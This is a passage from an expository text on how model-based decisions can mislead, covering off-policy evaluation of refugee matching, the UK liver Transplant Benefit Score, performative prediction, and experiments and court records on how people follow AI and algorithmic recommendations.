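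In both examples the model is accurate on average over past cases, but the optimiser selects the rare cases where the model is too optimistic. Random assignment doesn't prevent this if few people received the rare action. Bastani and colleagues think the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. With very little data, the models are so unstable that nobody trusts them, and with a great deal, researchers can check a decision rule without relying on a model. In between, a model can pass every standard test while there is still too little data to reveal its errors.

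### What real refugee records show

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, answered the criticism with records from Global Refuge, a large American resettlement agency. Several of them had proposed the method in 2018. This time they used inverse probability weighting, which needs no predicted outcomes. It considers only the refugees whom the agency happened to send to the same place that the algorithm would have chosen:

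estimated employment rate = sum of (Y / π) ÷ sum of (1 / π)

Both sums include only these matching refugees. Y is 1 for a refugee who found work and 0 for one who did not, and π is the probability that the agency would send that refugee to that place. Dividing by π gives more weight to people in places that received few refugees, because each of them represents many others whom the algorithm would also have sent there.

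The method counts only people whose past assignment matched the recommendation. It is valid if that assignment was effectively random, but it discards most of the data. If each refugee had been equally likely to go to any of 43 locations, only about 23 of 1,000 would match. An employment rate based on 23 people has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way.

Bansak and colleagues therefore also used augmented inverse probability weighting. This method starts from the model's predictions for everyone and corrects them using its errors on the matching refugees. If the assignment probabilities are right, a poor model makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

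The table gives some of their estimates, in percentage points above the real employment rate of about 34%, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In the pooled rows, the algorithm treated all locations that received less than 1% of refugees as a single place.

| Refugees assigned | Model-based | Inverse probability weighting | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 study's data | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
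| The same, pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| All of 2016 | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| The same, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

Across the ten versions of the analysis, plain inverse probability weighting gave gains of between 1.6 and 20.7 points, and four of the intervals included zero. The model-based figure was higher than the weighted one in four versions and lower in six, so it doesn't look consistently inflated. Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models pulled predictions towards the average and so understated how much location matters to different people.

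The reply is reasonable evidence that matching would have raised employment, but the size of the gain remains very uncertain. The ten versions draw on two overlapping sets of refugees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations would be. They also assume that sending one refugee to a town doesn't affect another's chance of a job there, which may be false in a small town with few employers. The two papers are compatible, because Bastani and colleagues say their simulation shows only that model-based evaluation would have reported a gain whether or not the matching worked, and doesn't prove the matching ineffective.

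### Remedies and what they cost

Weighting avoids a model's errors but makes estimates less precise. Pooling small locations recovers some precision, but the algorithm can then no longer choose between them. If officials chose past actions for reasons missing from the records, weighting also gives a wrong answer.

Another approach is to calculate the likely bias and subtract it. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) gives an example that amounts to choosing among 100 projects. Fourteen would each earn 1, and the other 86 would each lose 1. A company has three noisy measurements of each project and funds those with a positive average. Based on the measurements, the funded projects should earn about 18.4 in total, but they actually earn about 3.0.

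The standard check is cross-validation, in which an analyst holds back one measurement of each project, chooses projects using the others, and tests the choice on the one held back. Here it gives −1.9, which suggests that the company should fund nothing. Cross-validation fails because a choice based on two measurements is much worse than one based on three. Gupta and colleagues propose a correction that estimates how much of the apparent profit comes from noise, which gives 2.95 without holding back any data.

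Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, derive a correction for a wider range of problems. It requires solving the optimisation problem only once, whereas holding back each observation in turn requires solving it once per observation. But the analyst must write down the cost function and the decision rule mathematically. In a test with 40 financial assets and 100 observations, uncorrected estimates made portfolios look too good and five-fold cross-validation made them look too bad, while the corrected estimates were accurate enough to identify the best setting. Bastani and colleagues object that such formulas generally assume the underlying estimates are right on average. That may hold when a company chooses one advertising plan for everyone, but it rarely does when a model picks a different action for each person.

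Caution can also be built into the decision rule. Suppose one plan has an estimate of 120 with a standard error of 15 and another has 112 with a standard error of 3. A rule that subtracts two standard errors gives them scores of 90 and 106, so the second plan is chosen. Other rules penalise large departures from past practice or restrict the choice to a few simple options. Bayesian methods pull every estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. In the example of ten differing plans, this would lower the winning estimate from 122 to about 111. As Bansak and colleagues note, this works only if the prior assumptions are reasonable. All cautious rules will sometimes reject an excellent option because little is known about it.

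A live randomised trial, like the one that compared two ways of choosing which Indian mothers to call, needs the fewest assumptions, but it takes time and many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in employment from 34% to 38%, an agency would need about 2,300 refugees in each group, and more if it places families together. A company that tests ten rules and reports only the best result reintroduces the winner's curse.

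### A wrong objective: the UK liver score

Even a real gain from refugee matching would only be a gain in employment at 90 days. Agencies use this measure as a proxy for refugees' welfare because few other signs of it are easy to track so early. But it could favour towns with many short-lived jobs, and collecting more data on employment at 90 days would not correct that.

The UK's system for offering donated livers shows how much can depend on the choice of objective. Until March 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre gave priority to the patients in greatest need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, then began to match most livers donated after brain death to named patients across the country. Its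 *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

For most adults, a Transplant Benefit Score decides who gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant defines it as

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The five-year limit is there because longer records were not available when the scheme began, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations. Two invented patients, whose lifespans are known for the sake of argument, show its effect:

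| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Total years gained | 27 | 11 |
| Years gained within five years | 2 | 4 |

The score would offer the liver to the older patient, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years.

Scores were modelled, partly with synthetic data, for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were equally ill by the usual measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older patients and 1,573 for the younger, because it was capped at five years, or about 1,826 days. Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older patients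 and 861 for the younger.

Some of that difference may be real, since older patients may well die sooner without a transplant. It may also reflect gaps in the data, because nobody observes how long people who receive a liver would have lived without it. Correcting an error in the prediction would require better statistics, but the five-year limit is a choice about which years count.

AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the *Financial Times* that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Edinburgh figures appear to support a slightly weaker claim, that many younger patients had to be severely ill before an offer became likely. An offer could become likely for some older patients even when they were too healthy to qualify for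 the waiting list.

People with liver cancer may be at a disadvantage for a related reason. Many have a tumour in a liver that still works fairly well, so their predicted survival on the list is long and their predicted benefit from a transplant is small. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) challenged the score's results in *The Lancet* and called for more transparency. Transplant clinicians replied in the same journal with *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). Defenders of the score argue that these patients are often stable while they wait, and that an early transplant can turn out badly if the cancer returns.

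NHS Blood and Transplant kept the five-year limit but updated the predictions in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped including whether patients without cancer were in hospital. The patient organisations understood that it had also made a change to help people with liver cancer, and asked whether this had worked.

The monitoring figures are mixed. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The pandemic makes the comparison harder. Neither measure tests the complaint about younger patients, because neither counts the years of life those patients might gain later.

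The score also leaves out quality of life. Some patients with liver disease suffer for years from itching so severe that they can't sleep or work, yet are in little immediate danger of dying. The scheme puts some of them in a separate group, which gets about 10% of the livers and isn't ranked by the score. The patient organisations want quality of life to count throughout the scheme.

A formal review of the scheme was under way by March 2025, when British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* later announced that the review committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead implementation. Rowe is one of the doctors who criticised the score in *The Lancet*. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the committee's recommendations, agrees that the scheme has to change and supports the proposals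 that would help the charity's members. The five-year score continues to rank patients until new rules take effect.

### When acting on a prediction changes the data

The liver score also affects the data statisticians might use to update it. Since 2018 it has helped determine who receives a transplant, so data on survival without one come increasingly from people the score ranked low. Future estimates will be distorted unless they account for this.

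The same thing can happen in the sushi shop. Suppose a tray costs 5, so the best order is the forecast itself, and the owner forgets to correct the sales figures for sold-out days. Average demand is 100 trays. The shop orders 100, sells 92 on average, and takes 92 as its new forecast. It then orders 92 and sells 87, orders 87 and sells 84, and orders 84 and sells 82. The gap between the forecast and average sales shrinks from 8 to 2, so the forecast appears to improve. Meanwhile, the number of trays customers want but can't buy rises from 8 to 18 a day.

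Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. Suppose an app forecasts the journey time on a road, and drivers avoid it when the forecast is long. If the real time in minutes is 60 minus half the forecast, a forecast of 60 produces a journey of 30. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of 30, which attracts drivers and produces a journey of 45. With further retraining, the next journeys take 37.5 and about 41 minutes, and the process settles at 40, where the forecast matches the real time.

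Perdomo and colleagues called such a point performatively stable and proved that repeated retraining reaches one if the data respond mildly enough to the forecast. If drivers reacted so strongly that each extra minute in the forecast cut the journey by more than a minute, the swings would grow instead. A stable forecast is accurate only for the conditions it helps create, and other conditions might be much better.

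Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues have shown that a model can harm patients when doctors act on it and still look as accurate as before, or more so. In a hypothetical group of 200 cancer patients, half have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. When doctors treated all of them, 40% of the first group and 60% of the second survived for two years. A model trained on these records correctly predicts these rates. The hospital then spares patients this harsh treatment if their predicted survival is below 50%. But fast-growing tumours respond well to the treatment, and without it only 10% of patients with these tumours survive.

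| | Fast-growing: survivors | Slow-growing: survivors | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Doctors follow the model | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 70 | 0.77 |

AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Thirty more people have died, but the model's AUC is now much higher because withholding treatment has made its pessimistic predictions come true.

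A careful analyst would notice that the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, of whom only 10% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data. The retrained model predicts 10% survival for these patients and 60% for the other group, doctors continue to withhold treatment from the first group, and both predictions are now correct. Further retraining would leave the predictions unchanged, and the hospital's new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours whose outcomes could reveal the mistake.

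A useful prediction can appear to fail because people act on it. If a model predicts that 40% of a group will die of an infection, and nurses respond so well that only 10% do, the model looks badly wrong. Retraining it on those outcomes would lower the predicted risk to 10%, and if the nurses then relaxed their care, deaths would rise again.

Both models predict outcomes under usual care, but the staff need to know the effect of each action. For the patients with fast-growing tumours, the relevant figures are 40% survival with treatment and 10% without, which make the decision easy. To keep these figures up to date, a hospital needs data on recent patients who received each option. Where doctors don't know which option is better, it can assign a small share of patients at random. Where they have good reason to think one is worse, it has to rely on older records or on trials elsewhere.

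## Experiments on people who are given AI recommendations

In the cancer example, the model did harm because the doctors acted on it. Real doctors might have noticed something was wrong and treated the patients anyway. Researchers measure how often people follow bad advice by planting errors in recommendations and comparing people who see them with people who don't.

### Instructions and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether the wording of advice matters. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The summaries randomly described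 each man as white or African-American, and some mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group received no advice. The others saw the output of GPT-2, a language model that is small by today's standards. Adam and colleagues had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat everyone alike. Participants saw the output either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The flag appeared exactly when the instruction would have recommended calling the police, so it carried the same information without naming an action.

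The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It compares African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary left out.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
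| Biased instruction | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. At a ratio of 1.54, clinicians who would call the police for 30 out of 100 white men would call them for about 40 out of 100 African-American men in the same situation. Biased instructions produced a significant disparity in all four columns, but biased flags did not produce a significant disparity in any of them.

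That doesn't quite prove that the wording made the difference, because Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately. For clinicians and African-American men, the intervals for instructions and flags overlap so much that chance could explain the gap. The evidence is stronger for adherence. When the biased model told clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.82 (interval 1.81 to 4.40), while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect (0.87, 0.57 to 1.33).

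Good advice also had less influence when it came as a flag. With the unbiased model, the factor for clinicians was 2.74 with instructions and 1.57 with flags. For non-experts it fell from 2.87 to 1.18, which is hard to distinguish from no influence. A hospital that switched from instructions to flags might therefore lose some of the benefit of an accurate system. The cases were vignettes, short written descriptions that stated race and religion. This may have put participants on their guard, so people who showed no bias here might still show some on a real call.

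### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises 2010 work by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained the bias as a result of people's limited attention. They argued that people give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling.

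Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. To detect either tendency, researchers need to know which recommendations were right as well as how often people followed them, because following good advice and ignoring bad advice are both sensible.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Some of the drop may be because correct suggestions helped, since the comparison doesn't include ratings made without suggestions.

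### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to AI advice, hoping that people will then judge the advice on its merits. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested this on 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor worked through 16 computerised cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, doses from an AI system, or the AI's doses with an explanation of which patient data had counted most.

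Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation prescribed fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from those that doctors without advice prescribed for the same patient. When the recommendation came with an explanation, the difference was 85 millilitres an hour. For the other drug, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

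The explanation had no measurable effect beyond that of the recommendation. Doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without it, so they may not have studied it closely. They rated its usefulness at around 2 out of 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. Several said the listed data made little medical sense, so a better explanation might have had a different effect. The experiment also cannot show whether the advice improved treatment, because there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis and the figures count changes in either direction, including any away from the AI's dose.

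The evidence on whether explanations help people recognise bad advice is also discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Nagendran and colleagues cite a similar result for psychiatric drugs.

### Errors that outlast the system

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed that bad advice can also affect decisions that people later make alone. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and classified each sample as positive or negative according to which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 images and got ten wrong. All ten were samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, a difference that most people can see without help.

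In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's labels got 2.2 of those ten samples wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The second, with 199 people, added a phase without the AI. People given the AI misclassified 35% of the critical samples while using it, compared with 6% for the unassisted group. After the experimenters switched it off, its former users still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the unassisted group. The former users were also more likely to repeat the AI's mistake on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

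In the third experiment, with 197 people, half began with the AI and half without. Those who began with it erred on 37% of the critical samples, and still erred on 33% after losing it. Those who began alone erred on 7%, then on 37% once they had the AI, so doing the task well alone first did not protect them.

Whether human review looks effective here depends on what it is compared with. The AI was wrong on 17% of the 60 images in the second experiment. People who used it were wrong on about 6%, and people without it on about 1%. A company that compared its reviewers only with the AI would conclude that they caught most of the AI's errors, and would miss that the same reviewers made fewer errors before it installed the AI.

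Vicente and Matute describe the inherited bias as a long-term influence, but the unassisted phase came directly after the assisted one, so the experiments show that the bias lasts for minutes. They can't show whether it lasts until the next day, or whether people would drop it after learning they had been wrong.

### Do warnings help?

An obvious remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the same kind of task. In their first experiment, 175 students were divided into groups that were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither. In the second, about half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. The third repeated this with 243 people and added a group that never used the AI. The table shows the percentage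 of critical samples that each group misclassified.

| Experiment | Group | With the AI on | After it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information | 29 | 19 |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20 | 13 |
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | No warning | 30 | 28 |
| 2 | General warning | 17 | 14 |
| 3 | No warning | 35 | 24 |
| 3 | General warning | 32 | 15 |
| 3 | Never had the AI | 4 | 6 |

The first two experiments look promising, although the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. In the third, the warning barely helped while the AI was on. After the AI was turned off, warned participants made fewer errors than unwarned ones, but this difference was not significant either.

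Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced inherited bias, because the warned group didn't differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did. As with instructions and flags, these two separate comparisons can't replace a direct comparison of the warned and unwarned groups. The warning may well have some effect, but this evidence doesn't justify relying on it as the main safeguard.

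In the third experiment, more than 80% of the AI's users noticed errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was about 20%, close to the true 17%. But knowing the error rate isn't enough to identify the wrong recommendations, which requires looking carefully at every sample. Warnings can also encourage algorithm aversion. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less willing to trust a fair model.

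### Human review of discriminatory advice

Lawmakers often rely on human reviewers to stop AI from discriminating, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Two large experiments on hiring and lending suggest that reviewers may not prevent discrimination, though people followed the AI's advice far more closely in one experiment than in the other.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The AI recommendations were simulated. In the "moderate" condition, they favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had favoured white candidates in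 a separate test. In the "severe" condition, they favoured one group every time.

For well-paid jobs, participants without advice chose a mostly white shortlist 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the advice was moderately biased towards white candidates and 90% when it was severely biased towards them. When the advice favoured non-white candidates, the rate fell to 25% with moderate bias and 9% with severe bias. With moderate bias, the participants' rate did not differ significantly from the AI's. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices when the advice was severely biased.

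Workplace training on unconscious bias often uses implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people link a race with high or low status. Taking one before the task seemed to shift choices by about 13% against the usual stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

The experiment made it easy to follow the advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie, and they received the same pay whatever they chose.

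For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The stakes were higher in this study because the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

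A third of the professionals worked without a model. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model, so Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

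Yet the discriminatory generic model changed who was chosen, as even a weak influence can if it always pushes in the same direction. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one, which also disadvantaged Italian applicants.

The fair model did not remove nationality bias, partly because professionals overrode it to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The experiment had given them little incentive to put fairness first, because it paid them for performance but not for treating applicants equally. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent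 discrimination.

Designers therefore cannot assume a fixed level of adherence. Adherence was nearly complete in a task with equal candidates and nothing at stake, but slight among professionals who had stated their own preferences beforehand and had money at stake. People did not reliably cancel out the bias in either case.

### Doctors working with language models

In the experiments above, researchers decided in advance how the advice would be biased or where it would be wrong, whereas trials with language models let doctors consult a working system. *AI Consilium* summarises three such randomised trials. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though the model did well on its own. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A 2026 trial tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both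 uses improved diagnosis, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. One possible reason is that they overrode some of its correct answers.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a danger alongside the benefit, and better models may not remove it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which includes a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, a doctor who checks every answer will find no error in 199 of them and will probably stop checking. Fluent prose might add to the problem by making a wrong answer sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

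Evidence from real consultations is less alarming, though harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which doctors' notes did not differ systematically between patients who had used the chatbot and those who had not. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting its assessments. The result would be the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly reached the conclusions they would have reached anyway.

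### What a laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments used written cases in which nobody could come to harm. The clinicians who chose to send the police were responding to fictitious cases, and the hiring and lending professionals had only a few euros at stake. Real consequences might make people more careful, but concern about liability might also make them more willing to follow a recommendation. Participants did not have to defend their decisions to a patient's family or a court. Albright's evidence on judges suggests that in a real job, a recommendation can shift the blame for a bad outcome.

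The participants also had little else to do. They made between four and 85 decisions in a session, with no patients waiting and no manager counting completed files. Automation bias seems to arise from divided attention, so a heavy workload would probably make it worse. But a real doctor can also examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, which participants responding to a vignette cannot do.

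Planted errors are also much more frequent than most organisations would tolerate in a working system. The simulated AI was wrong on 17% of the tissue samples and on 30% of the later mammograms. If errors are rarer, people have fewer chances to follow a wrong recommendation, but also less reason to check each one.

Habit is perhaps the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. In the second tissue experiment of 2023, people followed the AI's errors more often in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first, after only a few dozen images. Over months, this trend might continue, or people who learned how their cases turned out might discover where the system fails. Vicente and Matute (2026) cite one case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. They had apparently picked up the model's criteria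 without meaning to.

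## What judges and immigration officers do with recommendations

Unlike laboratory experiments, records from courts and government agencies show how people treat recommendations in their everyday work, where a bad decision may end up in the newspapers. But researchers can't plant a wrong recommendation in a real case, so they look for a natural experiment, in which a rule changed on a known date for some cases but not for others.

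### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Within a day of an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge, who decides on bail in a few minutes. Albright studied about 131,000 of these decisions, made between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that time, officers calculated a risk score from the same 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and earlier misdemeanour convictions added 2. Officers told judges only the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 to 24.

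The recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail came from a state law that was passed in response to crowded jails and took effect on 8 June 2011. A judge could still require money by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4.

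Albright calls a decision lenient if it doesn't require money. Her first method, differences-in-differences, uses high-risk cases as a control group because the law recommended nothing for them. She measured how much the share of lenient decisions rose among low- and moderate-risk cases and subtracted the change among high-risk cases. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all defendants' cases equally, such as a general shift in judges' attitudes. By this measure, the share of lenient decisions rose about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, or roughly 50%.

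This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law. They did before the law, but Albright could check less than 12 weeks, because Kentucky had changed its scoring formula in March. The same law also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That would have changed the mix of people judges saw, so Albright left those offences out.

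Her second method, differences-in-discontinuities, uses only cases near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after June 2011 only the one with 13 came with a recommendation. Lenient decisions were then 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of that gap arose because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants just below the cut-off, and because those defendants were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient decisions just above the cut-off.

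### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

The law also required officers to mention the risk level in the phone call, which had previously been optional. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were hearing the level for the first time.

Albright estimated how often judges had used the risk levels before the law by comparing cases on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. These cases got the same recommendation after the law and none before it, so only the label differed. The label changed the rate of lenient decisions by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after. If every judge used the levels after the law, the ratio of these figures suggests that judges had used them in about 80% of cases before.

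In the other 20%, hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could account for part of the 6.2 points. The old gap of 6.5 points came from a label that judges used only 80% of the time, so the full effect of the label was at most 6.5 / 0.8, or 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, so the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40%.

The lower figure depends heavily on the 80%, which Albright had to estimate from the few weeks before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having had no effect.

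A separate check makes that unlikely. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors on the checklist. A judge can see within seconds that such a defendant is low-risk, so the label adds almost no information. Yet lenient decisions in these cases also rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

Older evidence on sentencing supports this. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended. Judges gave longer sentences when the mistake raised the recommendation and shorter ones when it lowered it. These mistakes are a rough equivalent of the errors that researchers plant in laboratory experiments.

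### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that judges who want to avoid criticism lean towards money bail because the public sees only one kind of mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everybody can see that the decision went wrong, but if the judge sets bail that the defendant can't pay, nobody learns whether that person would have behaved well.

If a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant who then commits a crime, some of the blame can go to the legislature instead of the judge, Albright told the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's magazine in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). An official who departs from a harsh recommendation probably faces more blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

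Her data fit this explanation but don't test it directly. They count against the idea that recommendations matter only because they convey risk, since judges mostly knew the risk already. But judges might also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing took less effort than giving a reason. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) offer a broader theory in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, in which a recommendation becomes the default and departing from it has a downside, whatever the source. All of these explanations predict more lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk cases and no change for high-risk ones. A sharper test would compare judges who are about to face an election with judges who are not, because the first group should care more about blame.

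### Immigration officers and the missing release option

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change six years later. Software that assesses flight risk and danger helps its officers decide whether to detain or release people the agency has arrested. Until June 2017, the software could recommend release or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June, ICE removed the option to recommend release and made referrals two-thirds less frequent. The software then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

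*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after that date. Release, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The software now recommended detention for many people for whom it would earlier have recommended something else, but officers overrode its detention recommendations only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release.

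A gradual toughening of immigration policy would not explain a sudden drop on one date. But ICE altered the flight-risk scores at the same time as the recommendations, and Hausman can't separate the effects of the two changes. His study is therefore weaker evidence than Albright's that a recommendation has an effect of its own. It is good evidence that an agency can change its detention policy by editing software, without a public announcement.

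Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the software's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. Hausman compares these rates with those in two studies of courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Stevenson and Doleac examined diversion, a sentence that keeps an offender out of jail. The Kentucky figure in the table follows from Albright's estimates.

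| Decision | Lenient recommendations overridden | Harsh recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, Kentucky after June 2011 | about half | none made |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
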